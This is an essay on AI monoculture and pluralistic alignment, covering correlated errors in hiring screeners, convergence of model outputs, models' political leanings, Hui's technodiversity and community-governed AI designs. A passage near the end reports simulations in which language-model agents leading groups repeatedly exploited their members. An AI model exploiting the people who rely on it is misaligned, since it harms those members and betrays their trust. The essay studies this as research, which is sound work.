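Suppose 1,000 good candidates each apply to three employers, and each employer's screening program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good candidates. If the programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, so on average one of the 1,000 gets no interview anywhere. If the employers share one program, all three reject the same 100 candidates, who get no interview. Both arrangements produce 300 wrongful rejections, but independent programs spread them over about 271 people, 243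 of whom are rejected only once.

Real systems fall somewhere between these two cases. If the three programs gave the same verdict on half the candidates and judged the other half independently, all three would reject about 50 of the 1,000. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) warns that the usual advice to try elsewhere protects people much less when errors are correlated.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that employers can lose by sharing a hiring program, even an accurate one. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and the second firm chooses from whoever is left. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever the other does,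 even though both would do better if neither used it.

Here is an invented case. Three people apply, and only one is outstanding. Every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor, which is 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and 0.45 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking then puts the outstanding candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 61 per cent of the time. These are a firm's chances of hiring that candidate:

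| | The other firm ranks for itself | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The firm ranks for itself | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| The firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms choose it, each ends up with 43.9 per cent instead of 44.2. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the outstanding candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a second firm with its own ranking might have hired her.

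The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. That is somewhat reassuring for employers, but a small overall loss can still include a large loss for the people who get no interviews.

### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

Employers who buy AI screeners from different companies may not be getting independent judgements, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models, the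 figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who get a question wrong might also choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. But tempting answers do not easily explain why a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. An employer that bought both as a precaution would, in effect, have had only one model.

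On the larger set, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture by about 8. Pairs that shared neither still agreed about 40 per cent of the time. On the set with 71 models, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a developer added only 2. If this pattern holds, rival companies may be making their models more alike as they improve them.

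Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs against job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. A second simulation let each firm hire one person and let applicants choose between offers. Those who found work came closest to their first choice when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers.

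Post-training seems to make models' hiring decisions more alike. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested pretrained and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten organisations, including Google, Alibaba and IBM. Each model saw a vacancy and two invented applicants and chose one to call back. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. Systemic exclusion, in which an applicant is rejected everywhere, rose from 5.6 per cent with the pretrained models to 17.3 per cent with the post-trained ones.

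Much of the new agreement probably arose because the post-trained models were better at choosing applicants by their qualifications. But they were also 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, and the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent between demographic groups. In the Olmo models, both the age bias and the biggest improvement in judging qualifications came from training on example answers. Human employers discriminate too, but less uniformly. Bone and colleagues cite a large American study in which employers were 2.1 per cent less likely to call back Black applicants, but this varied greatly between employers. An applicant who meets a prejudiced manager may be treated more fairly elsewhere, but this is less likely if every firm's software has the same bias.

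*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were also strongly correlated, at between 0.74 and 0.82 on 568 yes-or-no questions. The paper suggests that the models share much of their web text and have similar architectures and training on human feedback. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because an unexpected event makes even independent, sensible forecasters err in the same direction. The paper also notes signs that the models had seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

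### The river of time

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that different models also write similar things when there is no right answer. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers per model to each. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 means roughly the same content. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. Among the 25 models in the main analysis, the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models, whereas all 50 might have come from one model if each had its own style. Asked for a short description of some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

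The best-known example in the study is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, using a language model to label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. When they reanalysed 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2 per cent and weaving's was 3.3 per cent. The answers were still very similar, but they had one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than two clusters. Time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested,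 so this example exaggerates how alike models are in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is about the standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers score between 0.1 and 0.2 for similarity, though they offer this only as a guide to the scale. Two answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues measured such pairs and found that 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. The same-question pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

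Neither study asked people to write metaphors, and people might overuse the river too, since it is an old comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they leave open whether one exists. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett that did include people, and it found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. Together, these studies make it likely that rival models converge, but they don't show by how much. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so a user may be able to get some of the missing variety from one model without buying a second.

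### Different makers, different politics

Asking whose values each model reflects makes little sense unless rival models differ. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found that they do. They asked 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". This method is more realistic than a political questionnaire because an ordinary user might ask a model to describe a political figure.

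The researchers tagged the political figures with 61 positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each tag. A single axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7 per cent of the variation between the models' averages. Google's Gemini was near the progressive end, and Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were at the other. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did, and Soviet and North Korean leaders less favourably. Models also differed within a country. Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and the environment more than xAI's Grok did, and Alibaba's model looked more international than Baidu's.

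These differences are measured relative to an average, which suits a study of how models differ but leaves out what they have in common. The results for Arab countries come from only two models, both fairly small. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most companies disclose too little about how they make their models. A model's maker also isn't the only influence. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, so a single copy can express several political outlooks.

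Gemini and Silma ended up at opposite ends of the political map even though they are closely related, which suggests that values can differ when the underlying technology is nearly the same. SILMA AI says that it built Silma on Google's Gemma. According to Google's model card for Gemma 2, reproduced in Mozilla's *gemma 2 9b it llamafile*, Gemma comes from the same research and technology as Gemini. Silma's further training probably explains some of the distance. Language probably does too, because Silma answered only in Arabic and English, while Gemini answered in all six languages, and answers in the Western languages tended to be more progressive.

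Fine-tuning a shared base may therefore be enough to produce a large difference in values. This helps pluralistic alignment, and methods such as modular pluralism rely on it. Buyl and colleagues think competition between models with different outlooks would be healthy. They follow the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let opposing views compete instead of seeking neutral ground. So they recommend that regulators try to prevent a few models from dominating the market and consider supporting home-grown ones.

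### Where Hui's demand begins

Hui might welcome a home-grown model, but Silma would not give him a second technical lineage. Under the test suggested earlier, two groups work in different lineages if each would reject something the other counts as an improvement. SILMA AI advertises that its model beats others more than seven times its size and does better at most tasks in Arabic. A Californian company would want to make the same claims about its own model. Silma may judge politicians very differently from Gemini, but the makers of both want them to excel at much the same things.

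A new architecture doesn't meet Hui's demand by itself either. It could make a screener more independent, as the 8-point difference in Kim and colleagues' results suggests, but its maker could still want the quickest and most accurate rejections. Hui sees even the change from symbolic AI to neural networks as part of a history with too little variety. A system begins to meet his demand only when its makers have a different idea of what it is for. The labour exchange's system might qualify, even if its engineers started from the same base model as the firm's engineers.

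Doing a different job does not by itself make an AI system a new lineage. The makers of a spam filter and a chatbot may both want to process more text, faster, with fewer people. The labour exchange differs because it judges success differently. It would keep a slow system that found work for the last few residents, which the firm would replace. Even this is a modest kind of technodiversity by Hui's standards, since the exchange and the firm may still understand work and workers in much the same way.

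Kleinberg and Raghavan value diversity because it helps firms reach a goal they share. In their model, each candidate has one true value, the same for both firms, and a second ranking is useful because it may correct the first. Hui instead wants the goals themselves to differ. If one employer wants the fastest worker and another wants someone who will train apprentices, there is no single true ranking, and their screeners can differ without either being mistaken.

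Random selection shows how the two reasons differ. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the fewest applicants were shut out when firms chose whom to interview at random. Random choices are fully independent of one another, but they reflect no view of the world. An economist worried about monoculture might sensibly recommend a little randomness, but that would not be a new cosmotechnics. Hui's other objection, as Erasmus University Rotterdam reports it, is that judgement cannot be outsourced. Independent screeners do not answer this objection, because three employers who use three unrelated programs have all still outsourced their judgement.

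The two reasons overlap in places. Argia likens the single technology that Hui opposes to a monoculture, and his pesticide example is partly about people having nothing to fall back on when the dominant method fails. But different purposes do not guarantee independent mistakes. If the firm and the labour exchange both learned about workers from the same records, and those records omitted, say, years spent caring for a parent, both could overlook the same woman.

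## Can both kinds of diversity be had at once?

A society could have one technical lineage or several, and its AI systems could represent a narrow or a broad range of values. All four combinations are possible. By Hui's account, AI has only one lineage so far, so real systems illustrate only the two single-lineage combinations, and the examples of the other two are invented.

| | Narrow range of values | Broad range of values |
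|---|---|---|
| One lineage | A chatbot with a single default manner | A moderation model that applies each community's own rules |
| Several lineages | Three very different funeral systems that all teach one doctrine (invented) | The same three systems, open to every family's rites (invented) |

### Neither diversity brings the other

According to *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, popular chatbots usually present one friendly, helpful assistant, although the models behind them can play many characters. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Societal and technological progress* that chatbots are limited in this way because a company that cannot tell whether its user is in a quiet library or a crowded casino has to make its chatbot behave suitably for the library.

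*CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model, built on Google's Gemma 2, that labels online posts according to whatever written policy a community gives it. Communities can therefore apply different values while sharing the same underlying model. For example, a forum for the bereaved could ban jokes about coffins while a forum for undertakers allowed them. According to the paper, small forums are likely to benefit most because they cannot afford large moderation systems. The paper also notes that any gain in diversity depends on who adopts the model, which nobody can predict, and that the tests covered only English. All users must accept a form of moderation in which a program checks each post against written rules. This would not suit a community that expects an older member to speak privately with the offender.

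Diversity of technical systems does not guarantee diversity of values either. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) defines technological diversity as different designs for similar purposes, such as cars with combustion, steam and electric engines. By Hui's standards this variety is modest, since every driver wants much the same thing from a car. Suppose instead that a government with an official religion pays for three systems for mourners. One answers questions about burial at once. Another answers no questions and only calls the neighbours together on each of forty evenings. The third is an archive that releases a dead person's letters to the family one year at a time. The archive's makers would reject the speed that the first system's makers prize, so they work in different lineages, but all three systems teach that burial is the only permitted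 rite.

If the government dropped its doctrine and let Hindu, Tibetan and secular families adapt the systems, the range of values would widen without changing the lineages. The two kinds of diversity are still somewhat connected. The makers of the three systems already disagree about how much speed matters, so having several lineages brings at least some disagreement about what technology is for, though not necessarily about the dead.

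### Why the two look compatible

The two kinds of diversity are compatible because diversity of values concerns how a system treats the people who use it, while diversity of technical systems concerns which technologies exist. A chatbot that accommodates many values can exist alongside other technologies, just as a newspaper that prints many opinions can exist alongside a theatre in the same town.

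This shows that the two kinds of diversity are consistent, but people can have both only if three further conditions hold. Developers must be able to choose a system's technique and its values separately, or some values will be unavailable in some lineages. A successful general system must leave people with the money and the wish to build others. And whoever owns the general system must let other people help decide what counts as a value, because the values most likely to lead people to start a new lineage are objections to the product itself.

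### If values cannot be separated from technique

Gabriel doubts the simple thesis that developers can add values after perfecting the technical methods, but it still appears in work that takes pluralism seriously. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which wants AI to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, says that developers generally build "neutral" capabilities first and align them afterwards. Yet it also says that pretraining drives much of a model's later behaviour, so alignment must begin before training fixes these capabilities in the weights. If pretraining does have this much influence, the capabilities it produces are not entirely neutral.

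Values about what to do are easier to separate from a system's technical design than values about how to decide. Suppose a family believes that only the eldest aunt may decide where an old man should live, and that asking a stranger would shame the aunt. If the man's daughter asks a steerable model, it can explain this belief in the voice of someone who holds it, but it breaks the family's rule if it then advises her. It could refer her to the aunt instead, which would respect the belief but defeat the model's ordinary purpose of answering questions. A company that judges its chatbot by users' satisfaction with its answers has little reason to train it to do this.

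*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes a parallel disagreement about intelligence. Realists treat it as one general ability that a single algorithm could in principle optimise everywhere, and they look for universal ways to align systems, such as reward models that capture human preferences in every domain. Pluralists think there are several kinds of intelligence. They take systematic failures as signs that human-like cognition needs qualitatively different architectures, and they prefer to study how people work with AI in particular settings. Realists therefore have good reason to build one system and adapt it, while pluralists have an engineering reason to want different systems, whatever their views on cosmology. But the pluralists' argument from failures is fragile, because a failure that looks fundamental may disappear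 in the next model.

In June 2026 the Berlin research institute ICI held a symposium, with Hui among the speakers, on how intelligence relates to different cosmologies. The symposium programme, ICI Berlin's *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026), says that Hui's latest book is about AI but does not mention cosmotechnics or technodiversity, which leaves open how they relate to AI. One topic was whether embedding spaces could support non-Western cosmologies. An embedding represents a word or text as a list of numbers, so that things people write about in similar ways lie close together. Embeddings learned from a modern anatomy textbook would probably put the liver near the kidneys, while embeddings learned from classical Chinese medicine might put it near wood, spring and anger. If this worked well, one mathematical technique could serve both ways of sorting the world, and there would be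 less reason to worry about separation. Distance alone would still miss one-way relationships, because it is the same in both directions. In the theory of the five phases, for example, wood feeds fire but fire does not feed wood. A richer use of the same space might also record direction.

### If one general system crowds out the others

Klinger and colleagues explain why markets tend to settle on one design. The first copy of a new technology is expensive to produce and later copies are cheap, which favours whoever sells the most. A widely used design also attracts skills, infrastructure and compatible products, which make it more attractive. Neural networks benefited in this way from graphics chips developed for video games. Early accidents can therefore matter more than merit, as when military demand committed the nuclear industry to a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian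 use.

Better pluralistic alignment could strengthen this effect. Suppose 20,000 households could build their own system to help families care for elderly relatives, at a cost of $10 million, or $500 each. Each household would get $800 of benefit from the system, while a free general chatbot that understands little of their customs gives each $100. Building would leave each household $300 better off, so they build. Now suppose the chatbot's developer learns to represent their customs well, and its benefit rises to $400 per household. Building would still leave each household only $300 better off, so they keep the chatbot and never build their own system. Each household is $100 better off than it would have been with its own system.

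Nobody in this example has acted badly, and a researcher in pluralistic alignment could call the result a success. But the households didn't count any benefit to outsiders, who might have learned from the unusual system or used it when the general one failed. Klinger and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because whoever pays to maintain an alternative gets only part of the benefit. They cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers concentrate on the dominant technology even though society would gain if some of them kept working on another.

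Their own evidence suggests, but does not prove, that AI is narrowing. They sorted a large archive of research papers by topic and found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated, and that work involving private companies was less diverse and more influential than academic work. The study predates ChatGPT, and Hui asks for much more than a variety of research topics. The organisers of the Berlin symposium go further in ICI Berlin's poster, saying that a few companies in a few places dominate AI and that its rapid development is moving away from technodiversity.

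### If the owner decides what counts as a value

A company can offer what Mushkani calls outcome pluralism without procedural pluralism by presenting many perspectives but deciding alone which ones to include. It can especially easily miss objections to the product itself. For example, a rater comparing two answers cannot record that she would rather the chatbot had not answered unless the form includes that option.

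Companies have little incentive to give up this authority, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* adds that companies selling one consistent, usable product at scale have reason to make it respond in a single coherent way, unless institutions explicitly commit to preserving disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues end *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) by asking for further discussion of how far users should be able to customise a model. They leave open who should decide this, and the model's owner will decide unless another arrangement is made.

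Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, offer a mathematical reason to expect large owners to be less accountable. In their model, *m* people share a fixed cost *K* and let one of them, the centre, make decisions for the group. Each pays *K*/*m*. If one member leaves, everybody else's share rises by

K/(m − 1) − K/m = K/(m(m − 1))

If the cost is 60, the centre loses 10 when a member leaves a group of three, 0.25 in a group of 16 and almost nothing in a group of a thousand. Belonging to a larger group costs less, but its centre has less reason to treat any particular member well.

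In the model, this sets a minimum and a maximum group size. Suppose that handing over control costs a member 40 per round, that the centre can gain 1 per round by exploiting a member, that an exploited member notices and leaves half the time, and that the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another round. With a cost of 60, a group needs at least three members to be worth joining, and the threat of leaving restrains the centre only in groups of up to 16. Thirty people who all wanted to hand over control to an accountable centre would need at least two centres.

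The model fits AI companies imperfectly, because even a large company that charges a monthly fee loses the whole fee when a customer leaves. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that reputation, audits, the law or members leaving together could keep a larger centre honest. The model does show why the threat of leaving matters, and that threat is empty if people have nowhere else to go. Crowding out alternatives therefore also strengthens the owner's authority over values.

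Several centres of authority can all rely on the same kind of technology. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations in which 30 AI agents could form groups. The agents repeatedly formed several groups, which grew, exploited their members, lost them and formed again. Agents running on GPT-6 Sol exploited members more often than those on the smaller GPT-6 Luna in the same situations. All the agents ran on language models from a single company, so choosing between groups offered no technical variety.

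### What pluralistic alignment can say in reply

A researcher in pluralistic alignment may answer that only persons hold values, and that bad decisions harm persons, not a cosmotechnics. A girl in an Amazonian village, for example, may want to shop online and study in São Paulo. If her village's elders choose a technology that makes this difficult, the resulting diversity does not make up for her loss. Similarly, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls for developers to model disagreement within a community as information, instead of treating the community as having one fixed set of preferences. A single system that serves each person on her own terms can in principle do this, whereas a separate technology for each culture might leave dissidents within a culture worse off.

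This is a strong objection to assigning people to technologies by ancestry, with the same force as the essentialism objection to Hui. It counts less against offering people more kinds of technology. Individuals hold values, but they can practise some of them only together, as at a wake or in a choir. A system of individual accounts serves such values poorly even if it describes them accurately to each member.

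People also need systems that work across groups. Families include people who married in from other groups, and a hospital cannot run a different computer system for each patient's cosmology. Leibo and colleagues point out that groups constantly make claims on outsiders, as when an Indigenous community tries to make a developer negotiate under its customary land rules. But cooperation requires shared rules more than shared machines. Traffic law lets strangers drive different vehicles through the same city, and email passes between unrelated programs. Shared rules include their own categories, as the dictionary format built around English did, so people who cooperate across lineages would still have to argue about those categories.

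The most practical reply is that separate lineages are expensive. Every community that builds from scratch pays the high cost of a first copy, and a poor community may end up with something much worse than the free chatbot. Klinger and colleagues give three reasons for paying some of the cost anyway. Alternatives give people something to switch to if the main design proves defective. They serve users the main design suits badly, such as schools, which have less data than advertisers. And they supply ideas for new combinations, as when the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion by combining neural networks with an older method of searching through possible moves. Together these reasons justify some public money, but not an unlimited number of lineages. Klinger and colleagues warn that governments would find it hard to know which alternatives to support. The cost also falls sharply if a lineage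 can differ in purpose while using the same chips or even the same model, as the case of one family shows.

### One family and three designs

In a hypothetical case, a man with dementia lives alone and is still lucid some mornings. His daughter, who lives nearby, has cut her working hours to look after him and is exhausted. Her brother lives abroad, sends money and thinks a parent belongs at home. On a good day, their father says he wants to keep his garden and not be a burden. The family disagrees about what to do, who should decide, and whether care chiefly means safety, duty or company. People could also disagree about what technology should do for such a family.

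**A single steerable model.** The daughter can ask a chatbot how the choice looks from the standpoint of family duty and then from that of medical safety. Both positions remain available as answers, provided the developer supports them and the model represents them faithfully. In the spirit of Weller and Barkett, she could test what a recommendation depends on by changing one fact. If the answer based on family duty no longer recommends home care when a care home becomes cheaper, the original recommendation probably depended on money.

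The disagreement between brother and sister survives less well. Each can ask privately, name a favourite outlook and receive a better statement of what they already thought. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) distinguishes this apparent pluralism, in which a model adapts to many users, from interaction that brings a conflict of values into the open and works on it. The two leading models it tested adapted readily but did poorly at working on conflicts openly. The evidence is thin because the study covered only two models, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and three people coded the answers. The father appears in the conversation only in the description his daughter types.

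A congregation, a carers' association and a local health service could each give the same base model further training. This could preserve differences in the questions the models ask, as well as in their opinions. The carers' model might first ask how much the daughter has slept, while the congregation's model might ask who has visited. Different ideas of what care means could therefore shape the conversation before anyone recommends anything. If each organisation also chose its own examples and tests, it would have some authority over the categories its model uses.

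How much of this remains depends on how the models are combined. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) lists three methods: merging the models, showing their answers to a general model as examples, or federated averaging, which averages the updates from separate rounds of training. The first and last mix the models' weights, which might reduce the carers' question about sleep to a slightly greater tendency to mention tiredness. Keeping the models separate avoids this but forces the daughter to choose between them, though she may belong to both the congregation and the carers' association. Whoever trains the congregation's model also decides whether it represents the views of members who disagree with the elders. All three models still advise one person who types a question, because the developer trained their base model to do that.

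**A tool that convenes the family** would ask the daughter who the decision affects, invite those people, and ask each of them the same few questions. On one of the father's clear mornings, it would help him record what he wants. It would then show the family where their accounts differ, without ranking them or recommending anything, and set a date to revisit the decision. Its makers would judge it by whether the father was heard and whether the siblings were still talking six months later. They would count a quick, complete answer as a fault, so they would be working in a different lineage from the chatbot's makers even if both used the same base model.

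No study has tested a tool of this kind on families who care for a parent, though related designs exist. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* describes *ThingThing* (2019), a shared simulation to which users add their own small programs. The artists zzyw designed it to prompt questions rather than answer them. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* treats technology as a kind of relation instead of an object, and recommends that designers support reflection that involves a person's body, situation and relationships, as well as deliberate thinking about a goal.

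The convening tool preserves the disagreement between real people, in their own words, and gives the father a part in it. It leaves out views that nobody in the family holds. If none of them has heard of day centres, the tool will not mention one, whereas a chatbot with Overton pluralism probably would. The brother may also get his way because he pays. When the father goes missing at two in the morning, his daughter needs instructions rather than a meeting. The tool is also built on the value that families should decide together, which would serve her very badly if her father had beaten her as a child.

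The family could use both kinds of system. The convening tool might ask a steerable model to explain options that nobody has raised, and the daughter could keep the chatbot for emergencies. The household would then have two lineages and a broad range of values, at little extra cost. But a chatbot company could later copy the convening tool easily as a "family mode". If the company judged that mode by minutes of use, a family that settled everything in one evening would count as a failure, and the company would gradually change the design to keep families talking.

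### Modular and community-governed systems

The most common compromise is a system made of separately controlled parts. In modular pluralism, smaller community models advise a large one, which widens the range of values with few extra resources but leaves the large model and its job unchanged. Community governance goes further. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* describes African-language researchers who involve communities at every stage, from creating the data to training the models. People who control all these stages can change how the system's success is defined, and so could start a new lineage of systems, although they may prefer an ordinary translation program that works. They would also have to take over the safety and quality checks that a large company would otherwise provide.

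*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) gives a more radical reason for dividing authority. It cites a separate argument by Henselmans, Libert, Pier van Gosliga and Zwart that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders, and notes that stakeholders could set their own targets instead. Even if that argument is sound, it would justify having many targets, not many technologies. *CoPE* already uses one model with a different target for each forum.

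*Positive Alignment* comes closer to combining the two kinds of diversity, since it argues that communities should keep authority over the systems that affect them. But it starts from the fact that a few institutions make the base models billions of people rely on, and proposes making those models as universal and adaptable as possible. Such models would make dependence on those institutions more comfortable, but would not reduce it.

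Mushkani's procedural pluralism deals with the owner's authority more directly, and the convening tool would provide something similar within a family. But no company would have to share authority over a base model with outsiders unless a law or contract required it.

### The polychrome quilt

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, set out the most ambitious middle position in a 2025 paper. They borrow an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt of many colours rather than to getting a clearer view of something true and deep. They think much work on alignment depends on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the belief that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on one ethics. They compare this axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can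 replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They drop the axiom and assume that disagreement will last.

Alignment then becomes a question of how people can live together. Leibo and colleagues say that conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people never come to share values. An AI system should therefore behave appropriately for its setting. For example, a comedy writer's assistant should behave differently from a technical support assistant. Leibo and colleagues propose four principles: give systems enough information about their context, let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, keep updating those norms through feedback, and spread authority over many overlapping centres, from users to regulators.

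This accounts for disagreement better than averaging preferences does, and it does not require agreement on a list of reasonable views. It also partly answers the charge of relativism, since people can study which ways of handling conflict work without ranking the parties' values. Its weakest step is the doubt that people will converge on "fact-like" questions any more than on questions of value. Leibo and colleagues soften this by admitting that information can resolve some disagreements. The family needs that distinction, because the brother and sister may never agree on what a son owes his father, but they can find out how often their father leaves the gas on.

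Leibo and colleagues argue for a decentralised collection of specialised systems on grounds of manners. Even if one system could do everything, they say, using it everywhere would force it to be bland. Their proposal resembles Hui's, but they accept that a single generic foundation model could serve as the template for all the specialised systems, with its provider keeping the basic safety rules. The specialised systems could then differ in tone and norms while sharing one technique, one provider and one idea of what an assistant is, which is CoPE's combination on a larger scale.

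The concession also conflicts with two of their own claims. They argue that supposedly minimal or neutral principles always import assumptions from the moral tradition of whoever wrote them, and this must also be true of the provider's safety rules. A rule that the model must recommend professional care after a person with dementia has wandered off would seem neutral to many doctors and insulting to some families, and no community could change it. They also warn against letting any part of society become strong enough to threaten the rest, yet a company that supplies the template for every community's system could easily become that strong. Giving systems more context might increase this danger. To advise the family appropriately, a model would need to know the father's diagnosis, the state of the daughter's job and the history of her quarrel with her brother. Leibo and colleagues recognise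 the danger to privacy and suggest, among other safeguards, processing the data on people's own devices.

They offer the single template as only one way to build such systems, and their framework does not depend on it. Spreading authority across several base models, with some public funding for systems that have other purposes, would be consistent with all four principles. It would also let communities credibly threaten to leave. Hui told Romero Contreras that industry is making products, technology and ways of life more alike. For him, even several base models would be only a beginning if their makers still competed on the same measures.
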